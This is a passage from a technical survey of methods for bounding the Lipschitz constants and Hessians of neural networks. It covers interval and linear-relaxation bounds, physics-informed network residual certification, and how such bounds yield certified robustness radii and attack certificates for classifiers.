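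for all possible values of Δx and Δaᵢ. (This ρ is unrelated to the row length above.) The sum is never negative for a real pair of inputs, so √ρ is a valid Lipschitz constant. The condition says that a certain matrix has no positive eigenvalue, which turns the search for ρ and the weights into a semidefinite program, a standard type of convex optimisation problem.

Solving that program becomes too slow for large networks. Sharifi and Fazlyab timed the calculation on a drone controller with six inputs, two hidden layers of 32 neurons and three outputs. LipSDP took about 7.4 seconds, LipLT 0.16 and the product of norms 0.06, but LipSDP gave tighter Hessian bounds than LipLT.

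A compromise is to apply the LipSDP inequality only to LipLT's remainder and to choose its weights by a formula. For one hidden layer, this replaces ‖W⁽²⁾‖‖W⁽¹⁾‖ in the remainder with ‖T^½W⁽¹⁾‖, where T is diagonal and W⁽²⁾ᵀW⁽²⁾ ⪯ T. In the example with the doubled and halved coordinates, this norm is 1, so the whole bound is ½ + ½ = 1, which is exact.

### Unequal slopes inside a region

All these constants can become smaller if the input stays in a small region, because each neuron's pre-activation interval then limits its slope. For example, a tanh neuron with interval [1, 2] has slopes between 0.070 and 0.420 instead of between 0 and 1. Neurons then have different slope ranges, which complicates loop transformation.

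Each neuron i can have its own shift dᵢ. For shifts no larger than the midpoints, Sharifi and Fazlyab obtain

L(d) = ‖W⁽²⁾ diag(d) W⁽¹⁾‖ + ‖W⁽²⁾‖ ‖diag(β − d) W⁽¹⁾‖.

Shifting each neuron by its own midpoint can give a worse bound than not shifting. Their example has two neurons that both receive x₁ + 2x₂. The rows of W⁽²⁾ are (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the slopes range from 0.2 to 0.8 for one neuron and from 0.6 to 0.7 for the other.

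| Shift for each neuron | Lipschitz bound |
|---|---|
| none (product of norms) | 6.22 |
| midpoint, (α + β)/2 | 6.56 |
| half the largest slope, β/2 | 6.09 |
| numerically optimised | 5.96 |

The optimal shifts are about 0.5 for the first neuron and 0.24 for the second, whose slopes range from 0.6 to 0.7. The second shift is far below the midpoint of that range, 0.65. Raising it to 0.65 would add about 2.03 to the linear part but take only about 1.43 off the remainder, because the first neuron's remainder is still large and limits how far the norm can fall. The optimised bound can hardly be improved, because the Lipschitz constant would be 5.954 if both activations were straight lines with slopes 0.8 and 0.7, which the ranges allow.

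Sharifi and Fazlyab use half of the largest slope, d = β/2, because they can prove that the resulting bound is never larger than the product of norms at any depth. The remainder of each neuron then also has Lipschitz constant β/2. For one hidden layer, L is the average of ‖W⁽²⁾ diag(β) W⁽¹⁾‖ and ‖W⁽²⁾‖‖diag(β) W⁽¹⁾‖.

The rule does not use how far α lies above zero, so its bound is loose for neurons that are almost linear. If both slopes in the doubling and halving example lie between 0.9 and 1, the midpoint gives a bound of 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.15, while half the largest slope still gives 2.5. Both bounds are valid, so one can compute both and keep the smaller.

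### Separate limits for every neuron

Local limits can tighten the Hessian bound much more when each neuron has its own. Singla and Feizi had used one pair of local limits for all neurons, which brought no significant gain in deep networks. Sharifi and Fazlyab give neuron j in layer l its own slope limit βⱼ⁽ˡ⁾ and its own curvature limit hⱼ⁽ˡ⁾. Their bound is

K = Σₗ (m⁽ˡ⁾)² maxⱼ (hⱼ⁽ˡ⁾ Sⱼ⁽ˡ⁾).

Here m⁽ˡ⁾ is a local LipLT constant of the map from x to the pre-activations z⁽ˡ⁾. S⁽ˡ⁾ is the same sum over paths as in Theorem 4, except that each path uses the slope limits of the neurons it passes through. The maximum is also taken over hⱼ and Sⱼ together, so a neuron no longer inflates the bound if it strongly affects the output but has an almost linear activation, or if its activation is sharply curved but it barely affects the output.

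In the one-neuron-per-layer network with four layers and s = 2, every layer is increasing, so interval propagation gives exact ranges when the input lies between 0.2 and 0.3.

| Hidden layer | Pre-activation interval | Largest slope | Largest \|σ''\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.856 | 0.765 |
| 2 | 0.76 to 1.08 | 0.590 | 0.756 |
| 3 | 1.28 to 1.59 | 0.266 | 0.456 |

The global bound is 172. Using the largest slope and the largest curvature in the table for all three neurons lowers it to 101. Giving each neuron its own limits lowers it to about 28, which is nearly tight, since the second derivative at x = 0.2 is about −27.4. Most of the gain comes from the last two neurons, which are far enough from zero to have flattened out, whereas the shared limits allow them slopes as steep as the first neuron's.

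The improvement is smaller where neurons have not flattened. For inputs between −0.05 and 0.05, every slope reaches 1, and separate limits give a bound of 113, which is still good because the second derivative reaches about 100 there.

This example has only one neuron per layer, so it leaves out the losses from path sums and misaligned layers. Sharifi and Fazlyab also offer an alternative to the path sum that allows some cancellation. The largest sensitivity in a layer is at most a Lipschitz constant of the remaining network in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute changes), and LipLT also works in that norm.

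In the earlier example, a neuron feeds two tanh neurons with weight 1 each, and their output weights are 1 and −1. Its path sum is 2, although its true sensitivity always lies between −1 and 1. The linear parts of the two paths cancel, so LipLT gives ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1. The path sum is tighter in other cases. For example, if the weights into the two neurons are 0.1 and 1 and their output weights are 1 and 0.1, the path sum is 0.2 and LipLT gives 0.65.

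Sharifi and Fazlyab measured Lipschitz and Hessian bounds on randomly generated networks with 2 to 8 layers, two inputs, one output and 32 neurons per hidden layer. Overall, local LipLT gave tighter bounds than the product of norms and took far less time than LipSDP. Having only two inputs favours local bounds, because changing the input within a small region moves the pre-activations in only two independent directions. The experiment does not show how well the method works on images with hundreds of pixels.

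The composition rule can also use a separate limit on |σ''| for each neuron. Entesari and colleagues extend Theorem 3.9 by multiplying each row of TW by the corresponding neuron's limit before taking the norm.

### Anchored constants

A certificate compares a fixed input x₀ with other inputs, but a Lipschitz constant has to cover every pair of inputs. Entesari and colleagues therefore define an anchored Lipschitz constant, the smallest L(x₀) such that

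‖f(y) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ L(x₀) ‖y − x₀‖ for every y.

For tanh, the ordinary Lipschitz constant is 1, but the constant anchored at 2 is below 0.582. The anchored constant is the slope of the steepest line through (2, tanh 2) and another point on the curve, which it touches at x ≈ −0.77. Anchoring does not help at 0, because tanh has slope 1 there and an anchored constant is never smaller than the slope at the anchor.

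We can anchor the gradient in the same way. Let K(x₀) be a number such that ‖∇f(y) − ∇f(x₀)‖ ≤ K(x₀)‖y − x₀‖ for every y. The error of the linear approximation at x₀ is then at most

∫₀¹ K(x₀) t‖δ‖² dt = ½ K(x₀)‖δ‖²,

so K(x₀) can replace K in the Taylor bound. It is not a bound on the Hessian, which may be larger than K(x₀) at some inputs. What K(x₀) limits is the average of the Hessian between x₀ and y. For the slope of tanh, the constant is about 0.583 when anchored at 0 and 0.497 when anchored at 2, compared with 0.770 globally. Anchoring at ±0.658 brings no gain, since the curvature there is already at its global extreme.

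In the softplus example from the beginning, the margin is almost flat at x₀ = 0 and bends sharply only near x = 1, so its gradient changes slowly on average. The global K is 2, but K(0) is about 0.706. This raises the certified distance from 0.71 to about 1.19, compared with a true distance of 1.5. Unlike the local bound that stopped at 0.8, the anchored bound needs no region chosen in advance.

For compositions, Entesari and colleagues prove that

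L_D(f∘g)(x₀) ≤ L_f·L_Dg(x₀) + ‖Dg(x₀)‖·L_Df(g(x₀))·L_g(x₀).

The exact norm ‖Dg(x₀)‖, which a program can compute, has replaced one factor L_g. L_f remains global because the proof evaluates Df at g(x), which moves with x. If we subtract and add the other mixed product instead, the exact ‖Df(g(x₀))‖ replaces L_f, but the global L_g returns in place of ‖Dg(x₀)‖. Both bounds are valid, so we can use the smaller one at each step.

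The anchored constants of tanh have no closed form. Entesari and colleagues compute them once by bisection on a grid of anchor points and then look them up. A strict proof also requires rounding these values up to cover anchors between grid points.

In experiments on fully connected MNIST networks of several depths, the anchored Lipschitz and curvature bounds, averaged over the test images, were significantly lower than the global ones. However, anchored bounds require a separate calculation for each image.

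## Bounding each second derivative with intervals or linear relaxations

A curvature bound K puts the same limit on every direction. The alternative is to find a range for each entry of the Hessian over the region. These ranges form an interval matrix, which can then be converted into eigenvalue bounds. An interval matrix can show that a particular second derivative is negative throughout the region, which K cannot. It is also much larger than K, with 307,720 distinct entries for an image with 784 pixels.

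### Interval arithmetic and dependence

Interval arithmetic computes with ranges. The sum of [a, b] and [c, d] is [a + c, b + d], and their product runs from the smallest to the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd. To bound a Hessian, a program writes it as a sequence of sums and products (its computation graph) and applies these rules at each step. Each neuron then carries a range for its pre-activation z, one for each first derivative of z and one for each second derivative. If ∂ₐ is the derivative with respect to the a-th input, the neuron's output has second derivatives

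σ''(z) ∂ₐz ∂_b z + σ'(z) ∂ₐ∂_b z.

Interval arithmetic treats the factors of a product as if they varied independently. For example, the second derivative of softplus is s(1 − s), where s is the sigmoid. Both factors lie between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic bounds the product between 0 and 1. But s and 1 − s cannot both equal 1, and the true maximum of the product is ¼.

For a single activation, we can avoid this loss by using the exact range of σ'' on the pre-activation interval. But in a deep network, σ', σ'' and the derivatives of z all depend on the same input, and no simple formula gives the exact range of their product.

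Interval arithmetic can still give bounds close to the true range. For the earlier network with four layers, one tanh neuron per layer and weights of 2, separate norm limits for each neuron gave K ≈ 28 on inputs between 0.2 and 0.3. Interval arithmetic on the exact sum over layers bounds the second derivative between −28.1 and −6.7, and its true range is about −27.5 to −7.0. Since the upper bound is negative, the function must curve downward throughout the region, whereas K would also allow an upward curvature of 28.

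### From an interval matrix to eigenvalue bounds

Gershgorin's theorem bounds eigenvalues using only sums of entries. Every eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix A lies within a distance Σ|aᵢⱼ| (summing over j ≠ i) of the diagonal entry aᵢᵢ, for at least one row i. For an interval matrix, we take the lower end of each diagonal range and the largest absolute value in each off-diagonal range:

smallest eigenvalue ≥ minᵢ [lower end of aᵢᵢ − Σ max |aᵢⱼ|].

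The upper bound uses the upper ends of the diagonal ranges and adds the sums.

We can apply this to the earlier margin f(x) = tanh(x₁ + x₂) − tanh(x₁ − x₂) + 0.3 on the ball of radius 0.2 around (0.5, 0). Write a = σ''(x₁ + x₂) and b = −σ''(x₁ − x₂). On this ball, a lies between about −0.770 and −0.408, and b lies between 0.408 and 0.770. Both diagonal entries of the Hessian are a + b and the off-diagonal entry is a − b, so the interval matrix is

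| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | −0.362 to 0.362 | −1.540 to −0.816 |
| x₂ | −1.540 to −0.816 | −0.362 to 0.362 |

By Gershgorin's theorem, the smallest eigenvalue is at least −0.362 − 1.540 = −1.902 and the largest is at most 1.902. The matrix bounds N and M gave ±1.540. The interval result is looser because it combines a diagonal entry of −0.362, which requires b = 0.408, with an off-diagonal entry of −1.540, which requires b = 0.770.

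The interval matrix is still enough to prove that f curves downward along (1, 1). The second derivative in that direction is the average of the diagonal entries plus the off-diagonal entry, so it is at most 0.362 − 0.816 = −0.454. M gave a tighter upper bound of about −0.81.

Another method takes the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of midpoints and subtracts the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of half-widths. In the example this gives −1.178 − 0.724 = −1.902, the same as before. In general, either method can give the tighter bound. *INTHOP* (2025), which presents an optimisation method based on interval Hessians, compares Gershgorin's theorem with a variant of the midpoint method on a function of two variables. Gershgorin's theorem gives a lower bound of −860, while the variant gives about −1,332.

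The midpoint method has an advantage on very small regions. As the region shrinks to a point, the half-widths go to zero and its bound approaches the exact eigenvalue, whereas Gershgorin's theorem can be loose even for a fixed matrix. For example, the matrix with diagonal entries 4 and 1 and off-diagonal entries 2 has eigenvalues 0 and 5, but the theorem gives a lower bound of −1.

Scaling can remove this error. For any positive numbers dᵢ, we may multiply each |aᵢⱼ| in the theorem by dⱼ/dᵢ. With d = (1, 2), both rows in this example give a lower bound of 0, which is exact. *On the Efficient Gerschgorin Inclusion Usage in the Global Optimization αBB Method* (2013) studies how to choose the dᵢ and proposes two heuristics for improving them.

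The αBB method, which Androulakis, Maranas and Floudas introduced in 1995, uses an eigenvalue bound to find the minimum of a function over a box. If coordinate i runs from lᵢ to uᵢ, αBB forms

g(x) = f(x) − α Σᵢ (xᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − xᵢ).

The sum is never negative inside the box, so g never exceeds f. The Hessian of g is H + 2αI, so g is convex if α is at least −½ times a lower bound on the eigenvalues of H. An ordinary search can then find the global minimum of g, which is a lower bound on f over the box.

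In the tanh example, α = 0.951 is enough. If each coordinate moves by at most 0.14, the box stays inside the ball, and the gap between f and g is largest at the centre of the box, where it is α(0.14² + 0.14²), or about 0.037. At the corners, g equals f. A Taylor bound is instead exact at the centre and loosest far from it. Halving every side of the box divides the largest gap by at least four, so αBB works well with branch and bound.

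### Ranges for first derivatives

In the exact formula for a deep network's Hessian, each neuron contributes its sensitivity times σ'' times the outer product of its gradient with itself. Ranges for the sensitivities and gradients would therefore be enough to build an interval Hessian. *RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) gives an algorithm that can compute both, but uses it only for first derivatives.

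RecurJac assumes that the activation never decreases. With one hidden layer, each entry of the Jacobian is a sum over the hidden neurons of output weight times slope times input weight. The sign of the two weights' product determines whether the upper bound uses the neuron's largest or smallest slope, just as the sign of vⱼ determines which limit on σ'' to use in M.

In a deeper network, the output weight becomes a sensitivity that varies with the input. If the sensitivity's range excludes zero, its sign is known, so RecurJac can fix the slope at the appropriate limit. It then merges the fixed slope with the weights on either side, which removes one layer, and repeats the procedure. If the range includes zero, RecurJac uses the worst combination of slope and sensitivity. Fast-Lip, an earlier method, propagates ranges layer by layer without this merging.

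RecurJac can work backward from the output, which yields the sensitivities, or forward from the input, which yields the gradients of the neurons. The backward version runs once per output and the forward version once per input. On a ten-layer network for CIFAR-10 images, computing one Lipschitz constant took 10.5 seconds with the backward version and one to five hours with the forward version, depending on the variant. Fast-Lip took 2.4 seconds to compute one.

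The extra work relative to Fast-Lip gives tighter bounds. On an adversarially trained four-layer MNIST network, Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh certified an average change of 0.074 per pixel against the runner-up class, compared with 0.042 for Fast-Lip. They also used the signs of the gradient's entries to prove that a region contains no point where the gradient is zero, which follows if the range of at least one entry excludes zero. The largest region for which they could prove this was smaller for deeper networks.

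### Linear relaxation of products

An interval gives a quantity's range but not how it varies with the input, so later steps cannot cancel variation that two quantities share. Linear relaxation keeps some of this dependence by enclosing each quantity between two linear functions of the input, as CROWN does for network outputs. Applying it to derivatives requires linear bounds on products.

The standard ones are McCormick envelopes. Suppose p lies between p_L and p_U, and r lies between r_L and r_U. Since (p_U − p)(r − r_L) is never negative, expanding it gives

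pr ≤ p_U r + r_L p − p_U r_L.

Swapping the roles of p and r gives a second upper bound, pr ≤ p_L r + r_U p − p_L r_U, and two lower bounds follow in the same way. Any weighted average of the two upper bounds is also an upper bound.

For softplus, take p = s and r = 1 − s, both between 0 and 1. The two upper bounds on the product are 1 − s and s. Their average is ½, so the product is at most ½, which is half the interval bound but twice the true maximum. If we cut the range of s at ½ and bound each half separately, linear relaxation gives the true maximum of ¼ on both halves, while interval arithmetic gives ½.

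*Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies linear relaxation to gradients, mainly in ReLU networks. It adds the Jacobian computation to the network's computation graph and propagates linear bounds backward through both parts. Where a ReLU neuron's slope can be anything from 0 to 1, the method must bound the product of that slope and a sensitivity J.

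Suppose J lies between −1.5 and 1.5. The product then lies in the same range, and RecurJac uses the two ends as constant bounds, which are 3 apart. Shi and colleagues use the lines ½J − 0.75 and ½J + 0.75, which are 1.5 apart, and prove that no valid pair of lines in J is tighter. These lines are weighted averages of McCormick envelopes, with weights that cancel the unknown slope.

The table shows the resulting local Lipschitz constants, averaged over 100 test images. For these constants, the size of an input change is the largest change to any pixel. The times are for linear relaxation without branch and bound.

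| Network | Product of norms | RecurJac | Linear relaxation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers, fully connected | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 | 5 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers, convolutional | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 | 8 s |
| CIFAR-10, 6 layers, convolutional | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million | 30 s |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 6 layers, convolutional | 87 million | 714,000 | 25,100 | 137 s |

Branch and bound lowered the first constant from 688 to 397 in about 52 seconds, but barely improved the second within a minute. On a very small network where an exact method could finish, linear relaxation gave 12.28 and the true value was 12.13. No exact values are available for the last two rows, so their large constants may reflect both loose bounds and steep networks.

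### Second derivatives in physics-informed networks

A physics-informed neural network approximates the solution u of a differential equation. Its inputs are usually time and position. Training minimises the residual, the amount by which u fails to satisfy the equation, at sampled points. For Burgers' equation, which describes a simple fluid flow, the residual is

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x − (0.01/π) ∂²u/∂x².

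Proving that the residual is small everywhere requires a bound on a second derivative of the network. *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) computes such a bound with a method called ∂-CROWN.

∂-CROWN first runs CROWN to get linear bounds and an interval for every pre-activation. It then bounds the first derivatives, which contain products of activation slopes σ' and first derivatives from earlier layers. Finally, it bounds the second derivatives, which contain products of σ'' with first derivatives and of σ' with second derivatives from earlier layers. It uses McCormick envelopes to bound each product linearly. Wherever a pre-activation appears, it substitutes the linear bounds from the CROWN run instead of propagating back through the whole network. This loosens the bounds somewhat, but the number of propagation steps for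 each derivative then grows linearly with depth instead of quadratically.

The method also needs a line above and a line below each of σ' and σ''. Where a function curves upward, the chord between the ends of the interval lies above it and any tangent lies below it. Where it curves downward, the chord lies below it and any tangent lies above it. For tanh, σ' switches between curving upward and downward at about ±0.658, and σ'' switches at 0 and about ±1.146. Intervals that cross one of these points need tangents that pass through an endpoint, or a weighted average of two valid lines. Eiras and colleagues distinguish six cases for σ' and ten for σ''.

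With a limit of 10,000 seconds on Burgers' equation, ∂-CROWN used these lines to prove that the squared residual is at most 13. The bound rose to 434 with a simpler choice that used constants for the difficult intervals.

Both figures also rely on branch and bound. ∂-CROWN repeatedly splits the piece of the domain whose proven bound is furthest from the values found by sampling. Splitting the domain evenly instead gave a bound of 151 in about the same time. Interval propagation made 5 million splits within the limit, compared with 130,000 for ∂-CROWN, but its bound was 2,780. LiRPA, a general tool that propagates linear bounds back to the input, reached 178 with 19,000 splits.

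With 2 million splits, ∂-CROWN's bounds came much closer to the sampled values. The researchers ran all of these calculations on a laptop.

| Equation | Largest squared residual in a million samples | Proven upper bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.0180 | 0.103 | 3.2 days |
| Schrödinger | 0.00077 | 0.0056 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn | 10.76 | 10.84 | 7.8 days |
| Diffusion–sorption | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

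Sampling can greatly underestimate the maximum. For the diffusion–sorption network, the largest squared residual was 0.0011 among 10,000 samples but 21.09 among a million. Each true maximum lies between the largest sampled value and the proven bound, so the last two bounds are within about 1% of the true maxima.

All of these networks have two inputs and at most eight hidden layers of 20 to 100 neurons each. Eiras and colleagues bound only second derivatives with respect to a single input. A full interval Hessian would also need bounds on the mixed derivatives, an extension they call trivial.

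A small residual also does not by itself limit the distance between u and the true solution. To bound that distance, *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) instead replaces the differential equation with a finite system of numerical equations and bounds the error of the network's values relative to that system's solution. Separate terms account for the difference between the discrete and continuous solutions.

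### Automatic bounds on the Taylor remainder

A certificate can do without the Hessian itself if it has a direct bound on the error of the linear approximation. Streeter and Dillon (2022), in *Automatically Bounding the Taylor Remainder Series*, compute such bounds with an algorithm called AutoBound. For a function of one variable and a region around x₀, its quadratic version finds a range I such that

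f(x) − f(x₀) − f'(x₀)(x − x₀) lies in I·(x − x₀)² for every x in the region.

AutoBound follows the computation graph, but each intermediate result is a polynomial whose coefficients can be ranges. Take f(x) = exp(x²) with x₀ = 0.2 and x between −0.5 and 0.5. The inner function x² is exactly 0.04 + 0.4(x − 0.2) + (x − 0.2)². AutoBound has a formula for the tightest quadratic bounds on exp over the range of x², which is 0 to 0.25. Substituting the polynomial for x² into these bounds gives terms up to the fourth power of x − 0.2. Since x − 0.2 lies between −0.7 and 0.3, AutoBound can replace the cubic and quartic terms with quadratic terms whose coefficients are ranges. The final coefficient of (x − 0.2)² is the range I = [0.817, 1.538].

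As with anchored curvature constants, only an average of f'' between x₀ and x matters, so the interval I need not bound the second derivative itself. At x = 0.5, f''/2 reaches 1.926, which lies outside I.

This averaging explains part of AutoBound's advantage over interval arithmetic. For f(x) = x³, x₀ = 0 and |x| ≤ ε, interval arithmetic gives the exact range of ½f'', which is −3ε to 3ε. But the remainder is x·x², so the coefficient of x² only needs the range −ε to ε. Streeter and Dillon prove that for polynomials with terms above the second power, AutoBound's quadratic range is at most a third as wide as interval arithmetic's in the limit of small regions centred at x₀ = 0.

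Dependence between subexpressions that share a variable adds to the difference. For exp(x)/(2 + x), with x₀ = 0 and x between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic on the second derivative gives I = [−2.64, 4.04] and AutoBound gives I = [−0.141, 0.697]. AutoBound's interval is about one-eighth as wide, but still about 20 times wider than the best possible one, which is roughly [0.116, 0.157].

AutoBound also handles ReLU, because a remainder bound requires the function to be differentiable only at x₀. For x₀ = −1 and x between −2 and 2, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and ¼(x + 1)², even though its slope jumps at zero.

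With several inputs, the range I becomes an interval matrix for each neuron, so a layer of 1,024 neurons with 784 inputs has about 629 million ranges, which take up 5 gigabytes in single precision. *Universal Majorization-Minimization Algorithms* (2023), a companion paper, uses AutoBound for optimisation, where each step minimises an upper bound on the loss. It bounds the loss as a function of the variables being optimised, rather than a network's scores as a function of an image.

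### Comparison with norm-based bounds

Interval bounds on each entry of the Hessian keep sign information that norm bounds discard, but they lose the relationships between entries. For example, a softplus neuron with weights (1, 1) has the Hessian σ''(z)wwᵀ, which never has a negative eigenvalue. Every entry ranges from 0 to ¼, and applying Gershgorin's theorem to the resulting interval matrix gives a lower bound of −¼ on the eigenvalues. This bound is loose because the interval matrix loses the fact that all four entries are always equal.

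This loss can grow with the number of inputs. For example, a network might have 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 1,024 tanh neurons, random Gaussian input weights and output weights of equal size. The outer products of different neurons partly cancel in the global matrix bound M because their weights have different signs. They can't cancel in the interval matrix, where the range of each entry grows with the absolute values of the weights. By a rough calculation, the Gershgorin bound is then about 140 times the largest eigenvalue of M. Local limits reduce this ratio by narrowing the ranges, and the ratio may also differ for trained weights, which are not random.

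The amount of computation also rises steeply. For a 784-pixel image, carrying ranges for all second derivatives through one layer of 1,024 neurons takes over 300 billion multiplications. Building the interval Hessian from ranges for the sensitivities and gradients takes far fewer, roughly a billion per layer with plain interval arithmetic. The norm bound K takes about 150 million for a whole four-layer network and only has to be computed once for all images.

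If only one direction matters, the amount of computation hardly depends on the number of inputs. A program can propagate the first and second derivatives along that direction through the network, as ∂-CROWN does for a single coordinate. A certificate for a ball, however, has to cover every direction.

During training, K has to be calculated only once per pair of classes at each update, whereas entry ranges depend on the region and have to be calculated separately for every training image. A training loss could include these ranges, since they consist of sums, products, minima and maxima, but the computation is more practical with two inputs than with 784. Eiras and colleagues applied ∂-CROWN only after training. They found that a physics-informed network trained adversarially needed fewer splits than one trained normally to reach the same gap between proven and sampled residuals.

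## From a Hessian bound to a certified radius

The certified radius around an input x₀ is the distance at which the lower Taylor bound on the margin reaches zero. Below, f and g are the margin and its gradient at x₀, and f is positive because the classifier classifies x₀ correctly.

### A closed formula for the radius

If the input moves a distance r in any direction, the linear term lowers the margin by at most ‖g‖r and the quadratic term lowers it by at most ½Kr². The new margin is therefore at least

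f − ‖g‖r − ½Kr².

This floor falls steadily as r grows and reaches zero at

r = (−‖g‖ + √(‖g‖² + 2Kf)) / K.

The prediction cannot change to the rival class t at any shorter distance. Entesari and colleagues derive this formula and take the smallest radius over all rivals as the certified radius for the image.

Multiplying top and bottom by ‖g‖ + √(‖g‖² + 2Kf) gives the same radius in another form:

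r = 2f / (‖g‖ + √(‖g‖² + 2Kf)).

This version is better in a program, because the first one subtracts two nearly equal numbers when K is small. It also shows directly that the radius is f/‖g‖ when K = 0 and √(2f/K) when the gradient is zero.

The certified radius depends only on the lower Hessian bound N. If the smallest eigenvalue of N is −k, k can replace K, and if N has no negative eigenvalue, k is 0. A softplus margin with N = 0 therefore has a certified radius of f/‖g‖, however sharply it curves upward. The anchored curvature constant K(x₀) can also replace K.

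Multiplying all class scores by a constant multiplies f, g and K by the same constant and leaves the radius unchanged. A small K therefore indicates robustness only if the margin is large in comparison.

### When curvature beats a Lipschitz constant

At the point (0.5, 0), the earlier margin f(x) = tanh(x₁ + x₂) − tanh(x₁ − x₂) + 0.3 has value 0.3 and gradient norm ‖g‖ ≈ 1.573. With the global bound K ≈ 1.54, the formula gives a radius of 0.176.

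For the Lipschitz certificate, let s₁ and s₂ be the slopes of the two neurons. The gradient is (s₁ − s₂, s₁ + s₂), so its squared length is 2(s₁² + s₂²). This is at most 4, with equality at the origin, so the smallest global Lipschitz constant is L = 2 and the certified radius f/L is 0.150.

In general, the curvature radius is at least f/L exactly when the floor is still nonnegative at r = f/L. Substituting that distance and rearranging gives

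K ≤ 2L(L − ‖g‖) / f.

Entesari and colleagues prove an equivalent condition. In the example, K = 1.54 is well below the limit of 5.69. If ‖g‖ equals L, no positive K can improve on the Lipschitz radius. A larger margin f lowers the limit, because the Lipschitz radius f/L grows in proportion to f, while the curvature radius grows only like √f once the quadratic term dominates.

A larger K gives a smaller certified radius because the floor is calculated as if the gradient steepened at the rate K all the way from the input. With K = 100, the radius in the example would be 0.063 instead of 0.176. For very large K the radius is close to √(2f/K), so it shrinks towards zero as K grows, even if the network stays the same. For the unpenalised four-layer sigmoid network with K = 343,582, even an input with a zero gradient and a margin of 10 gets a radius of only 0.0076.

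Both certificates are valid, so we can keep the larger radius. We can do better still by combining them. At distance t from x₀, the gradient is no longer than ‖g‖ + Kt and no longer than L, so the margin falls at most at the smaller of these two rates. The rates are equal at t = (L − ‖g‖)/K. If the floor is still positive there, the radius is

f/L + (L − ‖g‖)² / (2KL).

In the softplus example from the first section, with L = 1 and K = 2, this gives 0.75, compared with 0.50 from L alone and 0.71 from K alone. Using both bounds makes no difference in the tanh example, because the floor reaches zero before the two rates meet.

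Entesari and colleagues compared the two certificates on a six-layer fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on K. The condition above held at every test image, so the curvature certificate always gave a radius at least as large as the other's. Without the penalty, a network of this depth would probably give the opposite result, because K grows so fast with depth.

### Proving that a misclassified input is near

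The upper Taylor bound can prove that the boundary is close. A proof of this kind needs only one direction in which the margin reaches zero, and the natural choice is straight down the gradient. After a step of length r in that direction, the margin is at most

f − ‖g‖r + ½Kr².

This ceiling first reaches zero at

r = (‖g‖ − √(‖g‖² − 2Kf)) / K,

which Entesari and colleagues call an attack certificate. It exists only if ‖g‖² ≥ 2Kf. Otherwise the parabola turns upward before it reaches zero, and nothing follows about whether a misclassified input is near. If the inequality is strict, the ceiling is negative just beyond r, so the classifier is certain to make a mistake there.

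In the tanh example the attack certificate is 0.213, so the distance to the boundary is between 0.176 and 0.213. The linear estimate f/‖g‖, here 0.191, always lies between these two values but is not itself a proven bound on the distance. Whenever the attack certificate exists, it is at most 1 + √2 times the certified radius for the same K, so the distance is known to within a factor of about 2.4.

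Entesari and colleagues computed attack certificates for a six-layer CIFAR-10 network that classified 56.19% of the 10,000 test images correctly. They found certificates for 808 images, 645 of them at a distance of at most 36/255. Those 645 images are 6.45% of the test set, so at most 56.19 − 6.45 = 49.74% of the images can withstand every change of that size, and the certified radii prove that at least 47.16% do.

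They conclude that the true share lies between those two values. But they also ran a PGD attack, which left only 48.46% of the images correctly classified. Each successful attack produces a misclassified image, which can be confirmed by evaluating the network once, so the attack gave a tighter upper limit than the certificates did. On another CIFAR-10 network, with every layer built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the method gave attack certificates for only about 150 of some 5,000 correctly classified images.

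The same is true in the tanh example, where evaluating f along the gradient direction shows that the margin reaches zero at 0.192, closer than the certified 0.213. The formula avoids the search because it needs only f, g and K.

### Radii from the local matrices

On the ball of radius 0.2 around (0.5, 0), the matrix bound N has eigenvalues of about −1.54 along (1, 1) and 0.816 along (1, −1). The gradient has components of equal size along both diagonals, so the upward curvature along (1, −1) raises the resulting lower bound well above the one from K.

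The certified radius is now the length of the shortest step δ for which f + gᵀδ + ½δᵀNδ = 0. There is no simple formula for it, but setting up the minimisation with one multiplier η gives

δ = −η(I + ηN)⁻¹g.

We then increase η from zero until the quadratic reaches zero, keeping I + ηN free of negative eigenvalues. In the example this happens at η ≈ 0.110 with δ ≈ (−0.025, −0.183), which has length 0.185.

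That is less than 0.2, so N is valid throughout the certified ball. Recomputing N on a ball of radius 0.186 raises the result only from 0.1851 to 0.1853.

Using M instead of K in the same calculation improves the attack certificate. The shortest step at which the upper quadratic reaches zero falls from 0.213 to 0.193. The local matrices therefore bound the distance to the boundary between 0.185 and 0.193. Solving numerically for the nearest boundary point gives a distance of 0.189.

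### The dual method

The closed formula looks at the network only at x₀. Singla and Feizi instead let the optimisation evaluate the real network at other inputs and use the Hessian bound only to guarantee that the optimisation succeeds. The exact problem is to minimise ½‖x − x₀‖² over all x on the decision boundary. They replace the constraint with a multiplier η and define

d(η) = minimum over x of ½‖x − x₀‖² + η f(x).

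At any boundary point x, f(x) = 0, so the expression equals half the squared distance to x. The minimum over all x, d(η), is no larger than this. So for every η with d(η) > 0, √(2d(η)) is a lower bound on the distance to the boundary.

The bound is useful only if a program can find the true minimum. The expression being minimized has Hessian I + ηH(x), so it is convex if no eigenvalue of ηH(x) is below −1. If the eigenvalues of H lie between −k and k′, where k, k′ > 0, it is convex for every η from −1/k′ to 1/k. A negative η gives no useful bound at a correctly classified input, because setting x = x₀ shows that d(η) ≤ ηf < 0. That leaves 0 ≤ η ≤ 1/k, so again only the lower Hessian bound matters.

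At the minimum, which we call x_η, the gradient of the expression is zero, so

x_η = x₀ − η∇f(x_η).

If η < 1/K, repeatedly applying the right-hand side converges to x_η, since each round multiplies the error by at most ηK.

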